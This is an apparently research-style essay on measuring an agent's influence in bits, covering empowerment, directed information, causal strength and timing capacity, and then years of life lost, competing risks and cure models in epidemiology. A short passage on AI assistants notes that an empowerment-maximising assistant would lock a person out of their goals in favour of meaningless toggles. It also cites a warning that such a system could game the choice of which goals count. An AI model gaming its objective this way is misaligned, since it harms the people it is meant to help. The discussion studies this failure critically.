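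The hitting time in this result is the expected number of attempts, not steps, and is just the reciprocal of a probability, so the result doesn't show that empowerment measures speed. The same formula would hold for an agent that controlled only the outcome. An agent that can choose between two end states reaches the one it wants in fewer attempts because it stops picking the wrong one, even if every attempt takes equally long. The number of steps matters only because a slow skill is less likely to reach its target before the stopping time. Also, a process with a real end state usually can't be restarted for another attempt.

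Ji and colleagues also have a version without restarts. At the stopping time, the agent picks a new skill and carries on from where it is. We can then ask how much the first skill affects where the agent is later. Empowerment here is the average reduction in the *temporal distance* to future states. When the states are discrete, the temporal distance to a new state is minus the logarithm of the average of bᴴ, where b is another discount factor and H is the number of skills the agent follows before it is in that state at a stopping time.

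The average of bᴴ is again a discounted probability of arrival, with time counted in skills rather than steps. A state can therefore be far away either because the agent takes a long time to reach it or because the agent will probably never reach it. This version comes closer to measuring speed, but it has the same ambiguity as the other discounted measures.

Their experiments show the effect of timing more directly. They calculated empowerment in an 8-by-8 grid divided by a wall with a narrow opening. With g = 0.5, empowerment was high both at the opening and in the middle of each side. With g = 0.95, the high values followed the position of the opening. Without a wall, empowerment was highest at the centre of the grid.

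An agent in the opening can reach either half of the grid quickly if it commits to a direction. When it looks only about one step ahead, having free squares on all sides is nearly as good as being in the opening, but over about 19 steps, being close to both halves matters more. As in the maze, the agent can eventually reach any open square from any other, so the opening's only advantage is that the agent can reach them sooner.

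### Is the horizon arbitrary?

Turner and colleagues object that n-step empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of the horizon n and ignores how the agent discounts the future. Letting n go to infinity doesn't always solve the problem, because empowerment may not converge. In one of their examples, it keeps changing depending on whether n is even or odd.

A simple process with this property has a hall and two rooms. From the hall, the agent chooses which room to step into, and from either room it must step back into the hall. Starting from the hall, it can be in either room after any odd number of steps, so its empowerment is one bit. After any even number of steps it must be in the hall, so its empowerment is zero.

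A random stopping time gives a definite answer. The agent is in a room at the stopping time with probability g/(1 + g), and when it is, the state reveals one bit. Its empowerment is therefore g/(1 + g) bits, which approaches 1/2 as g approaches 1. The stopping time also introduces the discount factor that Turner and colleagues say is missing. But someone still has to choose the discount factor, and for processes with end states that choice can matter as much as the choice of n did.

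Turner and colleagues give another example, where averaging over horizons doesn't solve the problem. In a simplified version, one traveller chooses between two stopovers, each leading to its own final destination. Another traveller chooses a stopover and then chooses either destination. Each traveller can reach either of two places after one step and either of two after two steps, so both have one bit of empowerment at every horizon. With a random stopping time, they still tie, at g bits each. POWER does distinguish them, because only the second traveller can combine either stopover with either destination, and so satisfy any preference about the stopover along with any preference about the destination. Turner and colleagues suggest that empowerment could distinguish them too if it measured the agent's influence on the whole path instead of one later state.

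That example is about what to observe, rather than when. The objection that the horizon is arbitrary is weaker when the situation sets one. If a patient needs a transplant within ten days, ten days is the right horizon for measuring a surgeon's influence on whether it happens in time. The score then describes control over an outcome defined partly by when it occurs.

When there is no natural deadline, we can calculate empowerment at many horizons and look at the whole curve. If a process has finitely many states and is certain to end under every policy, the curve approaches a limit as the horizon grows. This limit is the channel capacity from the agent's choices to the end state. If the agent can react to what it observes, the limit is zero exactly when every policy gives the same end-state probabilities. A curve that rises and then falls to zero, as in the hold-or-release example, therefore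 shows that the agent can affect the state along the way but not the final outcome.

The agent's ability to react is essential to this test. Suppose a coin lands in front of an agent, which then says "heads" or "tails". The process ends in A if the agent is right and in B if it is wrong. An agent that has to fix its answer before the toss reaches A half the time whatever it says, so its empowerment is zero. An agent that can look at the coin first can choose either ending, so its empowerment is one bit. Salge and colleagues expected that allowing such feedback would make little difference in most scenarios, but here it raises empowerment from zero to one bit. The original definition considers only fixed sequences of actions, so it would wrongly give the second agent zero empowerment over the outcome, however far ahead the agent looked.

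## Which variable should count as the outcome when influence is measured in bits?

A horizon sets when we look at a process, but we also have to choose what to count as the outcome, called the *outcome variable*. Empowerment in its original form uses the state at the horizon. We could instead use where the process ends, when it gets there, or everything it does on the way. This choice can determine whether an agent seems to have any influence.

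The following table compares three agents: the hold-or-release agent, one that picks one of two end states and enters it at the first step, and one that picks both the end state, again from two, and whether to enter it at step 1, 2 or 3. Each entry is the channel capacity, in bits, from the agent's actions to the variable.

| Outcome variable | Hold or release | Picks the ending | Picks the ending and the date |
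|---|---|---|---|
| End state | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| State after four steps | 0.31 | 1 | 1 |
| Arrival time | 0.60 | 0 | 1.58 |
| Whole path | 0.60 | 1 | 2.58 |

The hold-or-release agent gets its 0.60 bits by releasing with probability 0.27 at each live step and holding otherwise. Whether the process ends at a given step then gives about 0.125 bits about the agent's choice at that step, and the process lasts 4.8 steps on average. The arrival time carries more information than the state after four steps, because that state shows only whether the process has ended by step 4, not when it ended. The path adds nothing to the arrival time, since it is a run of live steps followed by the end.

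### Splitting the bits

Let A be an agent's actions, E the end state and T the arrival time. The chain rule for mutual information says that

I(A; E, T) = I(A; E) + I(A; T | E)

The left side is the information that the actions carry about the end state and the arrival time together. The first term on the right is the information about *which* end state the process reaches, and the second is the information about *when* it gets there, given the end state. If the route matters too, a third term adds the information that the actions carry about the path, given the end state and the arrival time.

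Suppose an event must start at step 1, 2 or 3, and the agent picks the step. If it picks each with equal probability, its actions carry log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, all about timing. The first term is zero because the event happens whichever step the agent picks.

If the agent can also choose "never", it has four options, so its capacity is 2 bits. How those bits divide depends on how it chooses.

| How the agent chooses | Bits about whether | Bits about when | Total |
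|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four options equally often | 0.81 | 1.19 | 2 |
| "Never" half the time, otherwise a random step | 1 | 0.79 | 1.79 |
| A random step every time | 0 | 1.58 | 1.58 |

The chain rule holds in every row, but each column reaches its maximum in a different row. The agent can send 1 bit about whether the event happens and 1.58 bits about when, but not 2.58 bits in total, because choosing "never" leaves no date to choose. So the chain rule splits the information for a fixed way of acting, but we can't find the total capacity by adding the separate capacities. They do add for the third agent in the first table, which can combine either ending with any date.

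The order of the split also matters. Suppose an agent chooses between ending A on Monday and ending B on Friday. The agent's one bit of influence counts as control over which ending occurs if we count the end state first, but as control over when it occurs if we count the date first. Counting the end state first is better for finding timing-only control, because the second term then includes only the timing information that can't be inferred from the ending.

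### Agents that react

The first term can also mislead when an agent reacts to what it sees. Suppose an agent holds the drunkard back only at the corner next to his home. Many holds are evidence that he has spent a long time near home, so they help predict that he ends up there, although they didn't make that ending more likely. One solution is to use the agent's policy in place of its actions. The agent picks a policy before the walk starts, so the choice can't reflect anything that happens later, and it carries no information about the ending if the agent's control is timing-only.

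Another solution is *directed information*, which James Massey introduced in 1990. For a sequence of actions X₁, X₂, … and a sequence of observations Y₁, Y₂, …, it is the sum over all steps i of

I(X₁, …, Xᵢ; Yᵢ | Y₁, …, Yᵢ₋₁)

Each term is the information that the actions so far give about the next observation, beyond what the earlier observations already gave. Suppose days are equally likely to be wet or dry, and the weather never changes between morning and afternoon. A woman looks out in the morning and takes an umbrella if it is wet. The mutual information between umbrella and weather is one bit, but the directed information from umbrella to weather is zero, because anyone who saw the morning's weather learns nothing more about the afternoon's from the umbrella. The directed information from weather to umbrella is one bit. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror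 of Empowerment*, recall a conservation law by which the directed information in the two directions always adds up to the mutual information.

*Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (Capdepuy, 2011) extends empowerment to agents that react to what they observe. It defines empowerment as the largest directed information from actions to observations that any agent, reactive or not, could achieve. It also replaces the final observation with the whole sequence of observations, so the measure includes control over when an outcome occurs.

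| Horizon | Empowerment over the final state | Empowerment over the whole sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.003 | 0.60 |

These figures are for the hold-or-release agent. Reacting doesn't help it, because all it can observe before the end is that the process is still live. The whole difference between the figures therefore comes from the outcome variable. Unlike the score over the final state, the score over the whole sequence never falls as the horizon grows, because a long record still shows when the process ended. With the sequence score, extending the horizon therefore no longer separates an agent that controls timing from one that controls the outcome.

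### Choosing a window

Directed information covers two sequences of equal length that both start at the beginning. Abel and colleagues generalise it so that the actions can come from one window of time, steps a to b, and the observations from another, steps c to d. Their *generalised directed information* adds up, for each observation i in its window,

I(actions from a to i or b, whichever is earlier; observation i | actions before a, observations before i)

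Observations before the first action in the window contribute nothing. Conditioning on earlier events removes the influence of those events. Without this conditioning, an early action that determined both a later action and a later observation would make the later action look influential.

Placing the observation window late excludes influence over when an ending occurs, but it also excludes influence over which ending occurs. With actions from steps 1 to 50 and only observation 50, the hold-or-release agent's score drops from 0.60 bits to less than 0.001. The agent that picks one of two endings at step 1 scores zero, because anyone who has seen the earlier observations already knows the ending.

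Changing what counts as an observation works better. If every observation is blank until the one at step 50, which shows the state, the hold-or-release agent scores 0.003 bits and the agent that picks the ending scores 1 bit. But agents in this framework react to the same observations that the measure records. An agent that needs to see a coin land before it can choose an ending would therefore lose that ability, and its score would wrongly fall to zero.

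This also affects Abel and colleagues' claim that their empowerment reduces to the original measure when both windows cover all n steps and the agent fixes its actions in advance. The claim is true if nobody observes anything until the end. Otherwise the two measures can differ. For the hold-or-release agent at four steps, the original measure gives 0.31 bits and the new one gives 0.39. The extra 0.08 bits are information about when the process ended within those four steps.

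### Information and intervention

Directed information can still overstate or understate influence. If an operator watches a hidden gauge and presses a button whenever a machine is about to stop, the presses seem to carry information about the stopping time even if the button isn't connected to anything. To find out whether the button is connected, somebody has to press it at times unrelated to the gauge.

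Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, measure how much one variable would reveal about another if somebody set the first by intervention, regardless of what would normally have determined it. One of their examples has two devices, each showing 0 or 1. They start with different digits, with either arrangement equally likely, and both digits change at every step. In one version each device copies the other, while in the second each flips its own digit regardless of the other's. Both versions produce the same records, so no measure based on records alone can distinguish them. The interventional measure gives one bit of flow between the devices in the first version and none in the second.

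The opposite error is to miss an influence that exists. Suppose a signal turns green or red with equal probability, and a dispatcher releases a train on green and holds it on red. Someone who has seen the signal learns nothing more about whether the train will leave from the dispatcher's action, so the directed information from dispatcher to train is zero, even though the train can't leave unless the dispatcher releases it.

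*Quantifying Causal Influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) shows that directed information fails in cases like this, and proposes measuring the strength of a causal link by cutting it. The receiving end then gets random inputs with the same frequencies as the real ones but independent of everything else. The strength of the link is the relative entropy between the original probabilities and those after the cut, which measures in bits how far apart they are. With the dispatcher's link cut, the train leaves half the time whatever the signal shows, so the link has a strength of one bit.

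However, a causal link can be strong without giving anyone control. In the earlier coin example, the agent that must answer before the toss can't change the chance of either ending. But for either result of the toss, changing the agent's word changes the ending, so the link from word to ending also has a strength of one bit if the agent picks its word at random. Somebody who picks lottery numbers is in the same position, because their choice affects whether they win but they can't use it to improve their chance of winning.

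Janzing and colleagues distinguish the influence a variable actually has, which mutual information measures in simple cases, from the influence it could have, which capacity measures. They prefer to measure actual influence, because capacity can depend on the effects of very rare inputs, which are hard to estimate from data. This is a good reason for a scientist working from observations, but it is less persuasive when the question is about control, because an agent can have a power it never uses, as when the lamp's owner always leaves the switch up.

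They also reject the *average causal effect*, which compares average results under two settings of a variable. This measure can miss an action's influence on timing. If one action makes an event happen at step 2 and another makes it happen at step 1 or step 3 with equal probability, the average wait is 2 steps either way. But the event's timing always reveals which action the agent took, so the capacity is one bit.

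None of these methods determines the outcome variable. Janzing and colleagues point out that describing causes always requires first deciding how detailed the description should be. With the April rain, for example, intervening would show that the rain carries up to one bit about the month of the fire and none about whether the forest burns.

### When dates count alongside goals

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, examine what this choice means for an AI assistant that tries to keep a person powerful. The person has one of N possible goals and T steps in which to attain it. An observer sees the path but doesn't know the goal. *Goal revelation* is the mutual information between the goal and the path. The paper proves that

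floor set by attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment

On the right, empowerment is the largest directed information that any behaviour could produce, so the person's actual behaviour can't produce more. The middle step holds because the goal can affect the path only through the person's actions. The floor on the left comes from how well an observer can guess the goal from the path. If no path satisfies two goals, the observer can guess whichever goal the path satisfies. This guess is right whenever the person attains their goal, so if they usually do, the path must reveal a good deal about the goal. With four equally likely goals, each of which the person attains with probability 0.9, the path reveals at least 1.37 of a possible 2 bits.

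The lower bound depends on the capability to attain goals, which Heitzig and Potham derived from axioms. The guarantee holds in only one direction, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show with two examples.

In the first, a person stands in a hub with four rooms, has three steps, and wants to enter one of the rooms. If the assistant leaves the doors working, the person can enter any of N rooms at any of T steps or stay in the hub, which makes NT + 1 paths and an empowerment of log₂(NT + 1). With N = 4 and T = 3, this is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits, but the path can carry at most 2 bits about the goal. If the person chooses all 13 paths equally often, the chain rule splits the 3.70 bits into 2.24 about where the person ends up, counting the hub as a fifth place, and 1.46 about when they enter a room. With 100 steps, empowerment rises to 8.65 bits, while the information about the goal still can't exceed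 2.

The assistant can instead lock the doors and switch on a board with seven toggles. At each step the person can flip one toggle or do nothing, so there are 8 options per step and 512 paths in three steps. Empowerment is 9 bits, but the person can't reach any of the four goals. An assistant that maximised empowerment would choose the board.

Leaving out the timing wouldn't change this choice. The board has 64 possible final settings after three steps, so the person has 6 bits of influence over its final state, compared with log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, over their own final location when the doors work. The assistant goes wrong because its outcome variable includes toggles that nobody cares about. *Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026) makes a similar point about agents that use their capacity on a distraction, and defines empowerment over a chosen feature of the final state. If that feature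 is which room the person ends up in, the board gives them zero bits of empowerment.

In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) give each agent a *sensor* that selects which parts of its future state count as the outcome. When every member of a simulated flock maximised its own empowerment, the flock split into two bands heading in opposite directions. In earlier work, agents that maximised the number of different views they could have in future stayed together and flew in the same direction. Shah and colleagues take this contrast as evidence that the choice of sensor matters, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

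Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' second example is an interface with two goals. When it works properly, the person attains either goal with probability 0.9. When somebody swaps the connections, pursuing one goal can only produce the other, so the person never attains the goal they pursue. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits in both cases, because an observer who knows about the swap can still work out the goal. So even information about goals doesn't measure whether people attain them.

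They also simulated 50,000 random situations, in 1,000 groups of 50, with eight actions and five possible outcomes. The chain held in every situation. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. The situation with the highest empowerment also had the highest goal revelation in 58% of groups, and the situation with the highest goal revelation had the highest floor in 42%. The simulations left out irrelevant toggles and swapped connections, so the measures may agree less often elsewhere. Every interaction lasted a single step, so the simulations don't show how much disagreement timing causes.

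Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive another floor, meant for monitoring a system in use, that deliberately ignores timing. It depends only on the proportion of interactions in which people attain the goal they pursue and the average number of goals a path satisfies. Entering the right room at step 3 counts the same as entering it at step 1. A delay lowers this floor only if it keeps people from attaining the goal in the time allowed or changes how many other goals the path satisfies.

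### Do bits about timing count as control?

Communication theory gives a good reason to take timing seriously, because timing alone can carry a message. Anantharam and Verdú (1996), in *Bits through queues*, studied a queue with a single server, like a post office with one clerk. Even if the sender can't control what the packets contain and every packet gets through in order, the sender can encode a message in the times at which packets join the queue, and the receiver can decode it from the times at which they leave. Random service times add noise but still let information through. The capacity is lowest when service times are exponential, meaning that a packet's chance of finishing in the next moment doesn't depend on how long it has already been served. Even then, the capacity is 1/e nats, or 0.53 bits, per average service time.

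If each packet also contains one bit, both the contents and the timing can carry information. Anantharam and Verdú (1994) point out that the link can then carry more bits per second than the server can handle packets. With exponential service, the best rate is about 1.06 bits per average service time. The contents alone could carry up to 1 bit in that time and the timing alone 0.53, but these maxima don't add because the contents carry most when the server is always busy, while the timing carries most when packets are sparse.

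In *Timing Capacity of Queues with Random Arrival*, Ferrante, Quek and Win consider a sender who is even closer to having delay-only control. The packets arrive at random, and the sender can only add extra delays before they leave. The sender can still use these delays to send a message, perhaps a secret one.

Feedback can also raise the capacity. It doesn't when service times are exponential, but *Bits Through Queues With Feedback* (Aptel and Tchamkerten, 2017) gives a condition on other service times under which it does. So an agent's influence over timing, like its influence over the outcome, can depend on whether it can react.

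These results show that people can use influence over timing, but not that it gives them influence over anything else. A prisoner who taps on a pipe can send any message and still be unable to open the cell. The taps can change the outcome only if somebody hears them and acts.

Adding timing bits to a score for control also raises practical objections. A choice among five dates for one unavoidable outcome scores log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, which is more than the 2 bits for a choice among four outcomes on a fixed date. An assistant that maximised the total would therefore let a patient choose which of five days to have a leg amputated rather than choose among four treatments, one of which would save the leg.

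The number of timing bits also depends on how finely we measure time. Someone who can start an event at any minute of an hour has 5.9 bits, or 11.8 if we count in seconds. This matters less when the timing is partly random. If we divided the steps of the hold-or-release example ever more finely, without changing how fast the process runs, the agent's 0.60 bits would rise only to 0.61.

Measuring influence in bits also doesn't capture the length of a delay. Choosing between step 1 and step 2 counts as one bit, and so does choosing between step 1 and step 1,000,000. Choices between end states have the same weakness, since a choice between two almost identical rooms also counts as one bit. We can make the number of end states as large as we like, too, by describing each room in finer detail, even including the dust.

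The best argument for counting when an outcome occurs is that people often have goals that depend on timing. If the person in the hub wants to enter a particular room at a particular step, there are 12 possible goals instead of four, and the path can reveal log₂ 12, or 3.58 bits, about which one they have. Nearly all of the 3.70 bits of empowerment then correspond to something the person might want. If they don't mind when they arrive, 2 bits is the better figure. Somebody still has to choose which goals to count, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an AI system that maximises people's capability to attain their goals could game that choice.

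## How is harm counted when the event is certain to come?

Bits don't measure the length of a delay, which is often what medical statisticians most need to know. Everyone dies, so an *exposure* such as smoking or polluted air can change only when a person dies and from what cause. Counting its harm in deaths can give a very different answer from counting it in lost years of life.

### Excess deaths and life-years lost

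Suppose 1,000 people would normally die at a steady 20 a year, between 10 and 60 years from now. One exposure makes all of them die a year sooner. Another makes 100 of them (2 of each year's 20) die ten years sooner and doesn't affect the rest. The *excess deaths* at any date are the deaths so far minus the deaths that would have happened by then without the exposure.

| Years from now | Deaths without exposure | Excess if all 1,000 lose one year | Excess if 100 people lose ten years |
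|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 | 400 | 20 | 20 |
| 55 | 900 | 20 | 10 |
| 60 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

After 60 years everyone is dead with or without the exposure, so the excess is zero in both cases, although each exposure has shortened lives by a total of 1,000 years. Before then, the excess depends on when it is measured. At year 5, only the exposure that affects 100 people seems to do any harm, but at year 55 it seems half as harmful as the other.

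Counting life-years lost doesn't require choosing a date. If 20 extra people are dead throughout a year, that year adds 20 life-years to the total, and summing over the whole period gives the life-years lost. On a graph of the number of people alive over time, this total is the area between the curves with and without the exposure.

Greenland and Robins (1988) give an extreme example in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*. Rabies killed every American born in 1860 who developed its symptoms. But all of them would have died within 120 years of infection anyway, so over that period rabies caused no excess deaths.

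Excess deaths are still the right measure when it matters only whether people have died by a certain point. Greenland and Robins give the example of the drug oxytocin and deaths during childbirth. The relevant outcome is death before the end of the delivery, so moving an unavoidable death from one hour of labour to another would not make a drug safer or more dangerous.

### Why can't we count the people affected?

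We might also want to know how many people died sooner because of the exposure. In the example, the answer is 1,000 for one exposure and 100 for the other. We usually can't get this number from real data.

Suppose two exposed people die at 60 and 70, and we know that without the exposure one would have died at 70 and the other at 80. Each may have lost ten years, or the one who died at 60 may have lost twenty and the other none. The ages at death are the same in both cases, so we can't tell whether the exposure harmed two people or one. A bigger study or a randomised trial wouldn't help, because nobody lives both with and without the exposure.

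The total loss is 20 years in both cases. To calculate it, we need only the average age at death with and without the exposure, not how much earlier each person died. This still requires a good comparison group, but finding one is an ordinary problem in epidemiology. To count the people affected, we would also need to know how the exposure works in the body. As Morfeld and Erren recount in a 2017 letter on air pollution, Robins and Greenland proved in 1989 that population data alone can't determine how many people were affected.

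The total can't be broken down by age, however, because the person who died at 60 lost ten years in one version of the story and 20 in the other. Robins and Greenland examined this problem in a 1991 paper. It also arises when researchers try to divide the lost years among causes of death.

Greenland and Robins give an example in which compensation depends on the missing information. Soldiers are exposed to radiation in a nuclear weapons test, and 24 of them develop leukaemia within 20 years, when 18 would have done so without the test. If the radiation brought every case forward by five years, it harmed all 24, even though 18 would have fallen ill within the 20 years anyway. If it caused mutations in six soldiers and did nothing to the others, it harmed six. Under a law that compensates anyone whose illness was more likely than not due to the exposure, every soldier with leukaemia would qualify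 in the first scenario. In the second, a soldier picked at random from the 24 would have only a 25% chance of being one of the six, and so would not qualify.

Even if we knew how many people an exposure affected, we wouldn't know how badly it affected them. Tay-Sachs disease and Huntington's disease both shorten the lives of nearly everyone who has them, but Tay-Sachs kills in early childhood, while people with Huntington's usually live well into adulthood. Greenland and Robins don't think life-years are always the better measure. They argue that it would be a matter of social concern if homelessness hastened a large share of deaths, even if some of the people saved from freezing would soon have died of alcoholism.

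### The dispute over "premature deaths"

These problems matter most in research on air pollution, where governments and newspapers often quote a number of premature deaths. Rabl and colleagues (2011) point out that pollution brings deaths forward without changing their total number. A rise in deaths after a smoggy week must therefore be followed by an equal fall later. In a population with steady births and no migration, permanently cleaner air reduces the yearly number of deaths for a while, but it then returns to the yearly number of births, even though people live longer.

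Researchers usually calculate premature deaths from the *relative risk*, R, which is the death rate of exposed people divided by that of otherwise similar unexposed people. They multiply the number of deaths by (R − 1)/R, the *hazard fraction*. Morfeld and Erren criticise a European project that used this method with a relative risk of 1.064 for every extra 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air. The hazard fraction is then 6.0%, but the share of people who die sooner because of the pollution could be anything from 2.3% to 100%. (The letter gives the lower limit as 0.028, but its formula gives 0.023.)

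The lower limit is the largest excess at any date. If the excess at some date is 2.3% of the population, at least that many people have died who would otherwise still be alive. The upper limit is 100% because the pollution might shorten every life slightly.

Héroux and colleagues, who carried out the European project, replied that researchers say "premature" because total mortality has no avoidable or excess deaths. Morfeld and Erren agree that there are none in the long run, but this doesn't mean the hazard fraction gives the number of deaths that came early.

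The hazard fraction can still give the right number of life-years lost. Greenland and Robins consider an exposure that halves everyone's remaining life, in a population with a constant death rate. Suppose the average remaining life falls from 40 years to 20. The death rate doubles, so the hazard fraction is 1/2, even though the exposure shortens everyone's life. Unexposed people of any age have 40 years left on average, so counting 40 lost years for half of the deaths gives 20 years per person, which is the true average loss.

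The calculation works for any pattern of death rates. It treats the extra risk as a separate accident that kills some people at random, each of whom loses all the years an unexposed person of the same age could expect to live. The real exposure may instead shorten everyone's life a little, but the total loss is the same because the same number of people are alive at each date in both cases.

Two 2026 studies calculate life-years lost by multiplying the premature deaths in each age group by the average remaining life expectancy at that age. *Mortality Burden and Years of Life Lost Attributable to Air Pollution* covers the Italian region of Liguria, and *Premature mortality and years of life lost attributable to ambient air pollution* covers Israel. The total life-years lost are more trustworthy than the death counts used to calculate them, though they may be slightly low if the life expectancies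 come from people who already breathe polluted air. The figures for separate age groups don't measure how much life the people who died at those ages lost.

Rubo and Czuppon (2023), in *How should we speak about years of life lost (YLL) values?*, warn that YLL values typically don't estimate how much longer the people who died would otherwise have lived. For example, an 80-year-old with advanced cancer would probably have died sooner than the average 80-year-old. In *Be careful when estimating years of life lost* (2020), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Morfeld says that much of the influential research on the global burden of disease overlooks Robins and Greenland's results. Gelman replies that health-adjusted life-years are still a good unit, and that the problem is how researchers estimate them.

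Different ways of counting the same harm can give very different numbers, as a British estimate of deaths from air pollution shows. COMEAP, a committee that advises the UK government, published *The Mortality Effects of Long-Term Exposure to Particulate Air Pollution* in 2010. According to the environmental news site edie, the committee estimated that pollution took 340,000 years of life in 2008, equivalent to 29,000 deaths, but thought that it had contributed to the earlier deaths of around 200,000 people. The average loss is 11.7 years if the total is divided among 29,000 people and 1.7 years if it is divided among 200,000. The Ecologist's *Air pollution linked to 200,000 premature deaths in UK* used the larger number of deaths in its headline, but reported that the committee thought the total survival time lost was probably the best description.

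*The brave new world of lives sacrificed and saved* also favours average loss of life expectancy. It argues that when an exposure contributes to chronic disease, it is more reasonable to suppose that the exposure contributes to death in everyone exposed, to varying degrees. This seems plausible for air pollution, which nobody in a city can avoid, but it is an assumption about biology, not something the death records show.

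Economists have a better reason to count deaths. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* explains that a policy typically lowers each person's risk of dying this year slightly, perhaps by 1 in 10,000. Researchers can ask what people would pay for that reduction and divide the answer by the change in risk to get a value per expected death averted. If the policy covers a million people, it averts 100 expected deaths this year, and nobody needs to know whose they are. The number of deaths has a clear meaning here because it counts only deaths within the year.

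But this number doesn't reflect how long people live afterwards. Nielsen, Chilton and McDonald (2026), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions and Health Improvements*, compare the effect of reducing the risk of death by 0.0004 for one year among 100,000 people aged 70 and 100,000 people aged 30. The reduction averts 40 expected deaths that year in each group. Average life expectancy rises by 2.25 days in the older group and 7.46 days in the younger one, or about 620 and 2,040 life-years in total. Nearly all of the gain comes from the years that survivors live after the first. Nielsen and colleagues therefore propose life expectancy as a common measure for government departments that currently value safety in different ways.

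### Dying of something else

An exposure or treatment can also change what people die of. Suppose patients die only of heart disease, at a rate of 0.04 a year, and cancer, at a rate of 0.02 a year. These rates are *cause-specific hazards*, the rates at which patients who are still alive die of each cause. The *cumulative incidence* of a cause is the share of all patients who have died of it by a given date. Suppose a new treatment halves the hazard of heart disease and doesn't change the hazard of cancer.

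| Years | Died of heart disease, untreated | Died of heart disease, treated | Died of cancer, untreated | Died of cancer, treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 16% | 15% | 16% |
| 30 | 56% | 35% | 28% | 35% |
| Eventually | 67% | 50% | 33% | 50% |

Slowing one cause of death gives the other more time to act, as in the race between two clocks. The treatment raises the share of patients who die of cancer from a third to a half, although it doesn't make cancer more dangerous and raises average survival from 16.7 years to 25. A researcher studying whether the treatment affects cancer should compare the cancer hazards with and without it, which are equal, while a hospital estimating how many cancer patients to expect should use the cumulative incidence.

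The doctors control only when the patient dies if "dead" is the only end state, but they also control which outcome occurs if "died of heart disease" and "died of cancer" are separate end states.

A common mistake is to treat patients who die of heart disease as if they had dropped out of the study. The estimated risk of dying of cancer is then 18% after 10 years, 45% after 30 and 100% eventually, with or without the treatment. These would be the risks in a world without heart disease, but only if the patients who died of it would otherwise have had the same cancer hazard as everyone else. The data can't confirm this, because they don't show when those patients would have died of cancer.

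*Cause-specific measures of life years lost*, by Andersen, Canudas-Romo and Keiding, uses cumulative incidence to divide lost years among causes of death. Over a 30-year period, for example, a patient who dies of cancer after 12 years has lost 18 years to cancer. The average loss to cancer across all patients is the area under cancer's cumulative incidence curve. Untreated patients lose an average of 10.7 years to heart disease and 5.4 to cancer, while treated patients lose 6.3 to each. The treatment therefore reduces the years lost to heart disease by 4.5 and increases those lost to cancer by 0.9, a net gain of 3.6 years of life.

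This describes the years that people who died of each cause lost before the end of the period. It doesn't estimate how long a particular patient would have lived without cancer, which Robins and Greenland showed the data can't determine.

### Telling late from never

Unlike death, some events may never happen. A cancer may come back years after treatment, or the patient may be cured. Statisticians use a *mixture cure model* to separate the two possibilities. Let P be the probability that the cancer ever returns, and let U(t) be the probability that it hasn't returned by time t among patients in whom it eventually will. The probability that a patient is free of relapse at time t is

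S(t) = (1 − P) + P × U(t)

A treatment can change P, U or both. Changing P is control over the outcome, and changing only U is control over timing.

Suppose that untreated patients all relapse eventually, with a hazard of 0.02 a month, and that nobody dies of other causes. One drug halves the hazard for everybody, so it only delays relapse. Another drug cures half of the patients and does nothing for the rest.

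| Months | Free of relapse, untreated | With the drug that delays | With the drug that cures half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 90% | 91% |
| 50 | 36% | 61% | 68% |
| 100 | 13% | 37% | 57% |
| 200 | 2% | 13% | 51% |

In a trial with 500 patients on each drug, about 452 on the first drug and 454 on the second would be free of relapse after 10 months. Chance alone could easily produce a much larger difference. The numbers are close because the early relapse rate depends only on P, the probability that a patient will ever relapse, multiplied by the monthly hazard among patients who will relapse. This product is 0.01 for both drugs (1 × 0.01 for the first and 0.5 × 0.02 for the second). By 200 months, about 67 patients on the first drug and 254 on the second would still be free of relapse.

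When researchers fit the model, a patient who relapses in a given month provides direct evidence about both P and U. A patient who is still well when the study ends at time L contributes only the probability (1 − P) + P × U(L), which is the chance of being cured plus the chance of relapsing later. If no patient stays in the study beyond L, we can raise P and move the extra relapses to dates after L without making the model fit any worse.

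Researchers can rule this out by assuming a particular shape for U, such as a constant hazard, but the estimate of P then depends on whether that shape also holds after the study ends. It is better to base the estimate on a long period in which many patients remain under observation and almost none of them relapse. However, a curve can also look flat because only a few patients are left. A later wave of relapses also remains possible after a flat stretch, unless doctors have medical reasons to expect none.

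Without such assumptions, even the direction of an effect on P can remain unknown. After 50 months, 64% of untreated patients have relapsed, compared with 32% of those who took the drug that cures half. The chance of ever relapsing could therefore be anywhere from 64% to 100% without the drug, and from 32% to 100% with it. The drug might lower that chance by as much as 68 percentage points or raise it by as much as 36.

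The trial does show that the drug helps during those 50 months. Patients are free of relapse for an average of 40.9 months with it and 31.8 without it. With the drug that only delays relapse, the average is 39.5 months, so this measure hardly distinguishes the two drugs either.

Anyone who estimates an agent's control from past runs faces the same problem. If every run is cut off after five steps, the hold-or-release process will still be live in 59% of the runs in which the agent always holds. An observer with only those records could fit a model in which holding prevents the end for good in 59% of runs. The agent can only delay the end because the hazard never falls below 0.1, and five steps of data can't establish that the hazard stays that high in later steps.

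## Is hastening or delaying an event a way of causing it?

We usually count something as a cause of a death if it hastens the death, but not if it delays it. Doctors say that smoking causes deaths, although every smoker would have died of something eventually. We don't say that a surgeon who gives a patient ten more years caused the patient's eventual death, even though the surgery also changed when it occurred.

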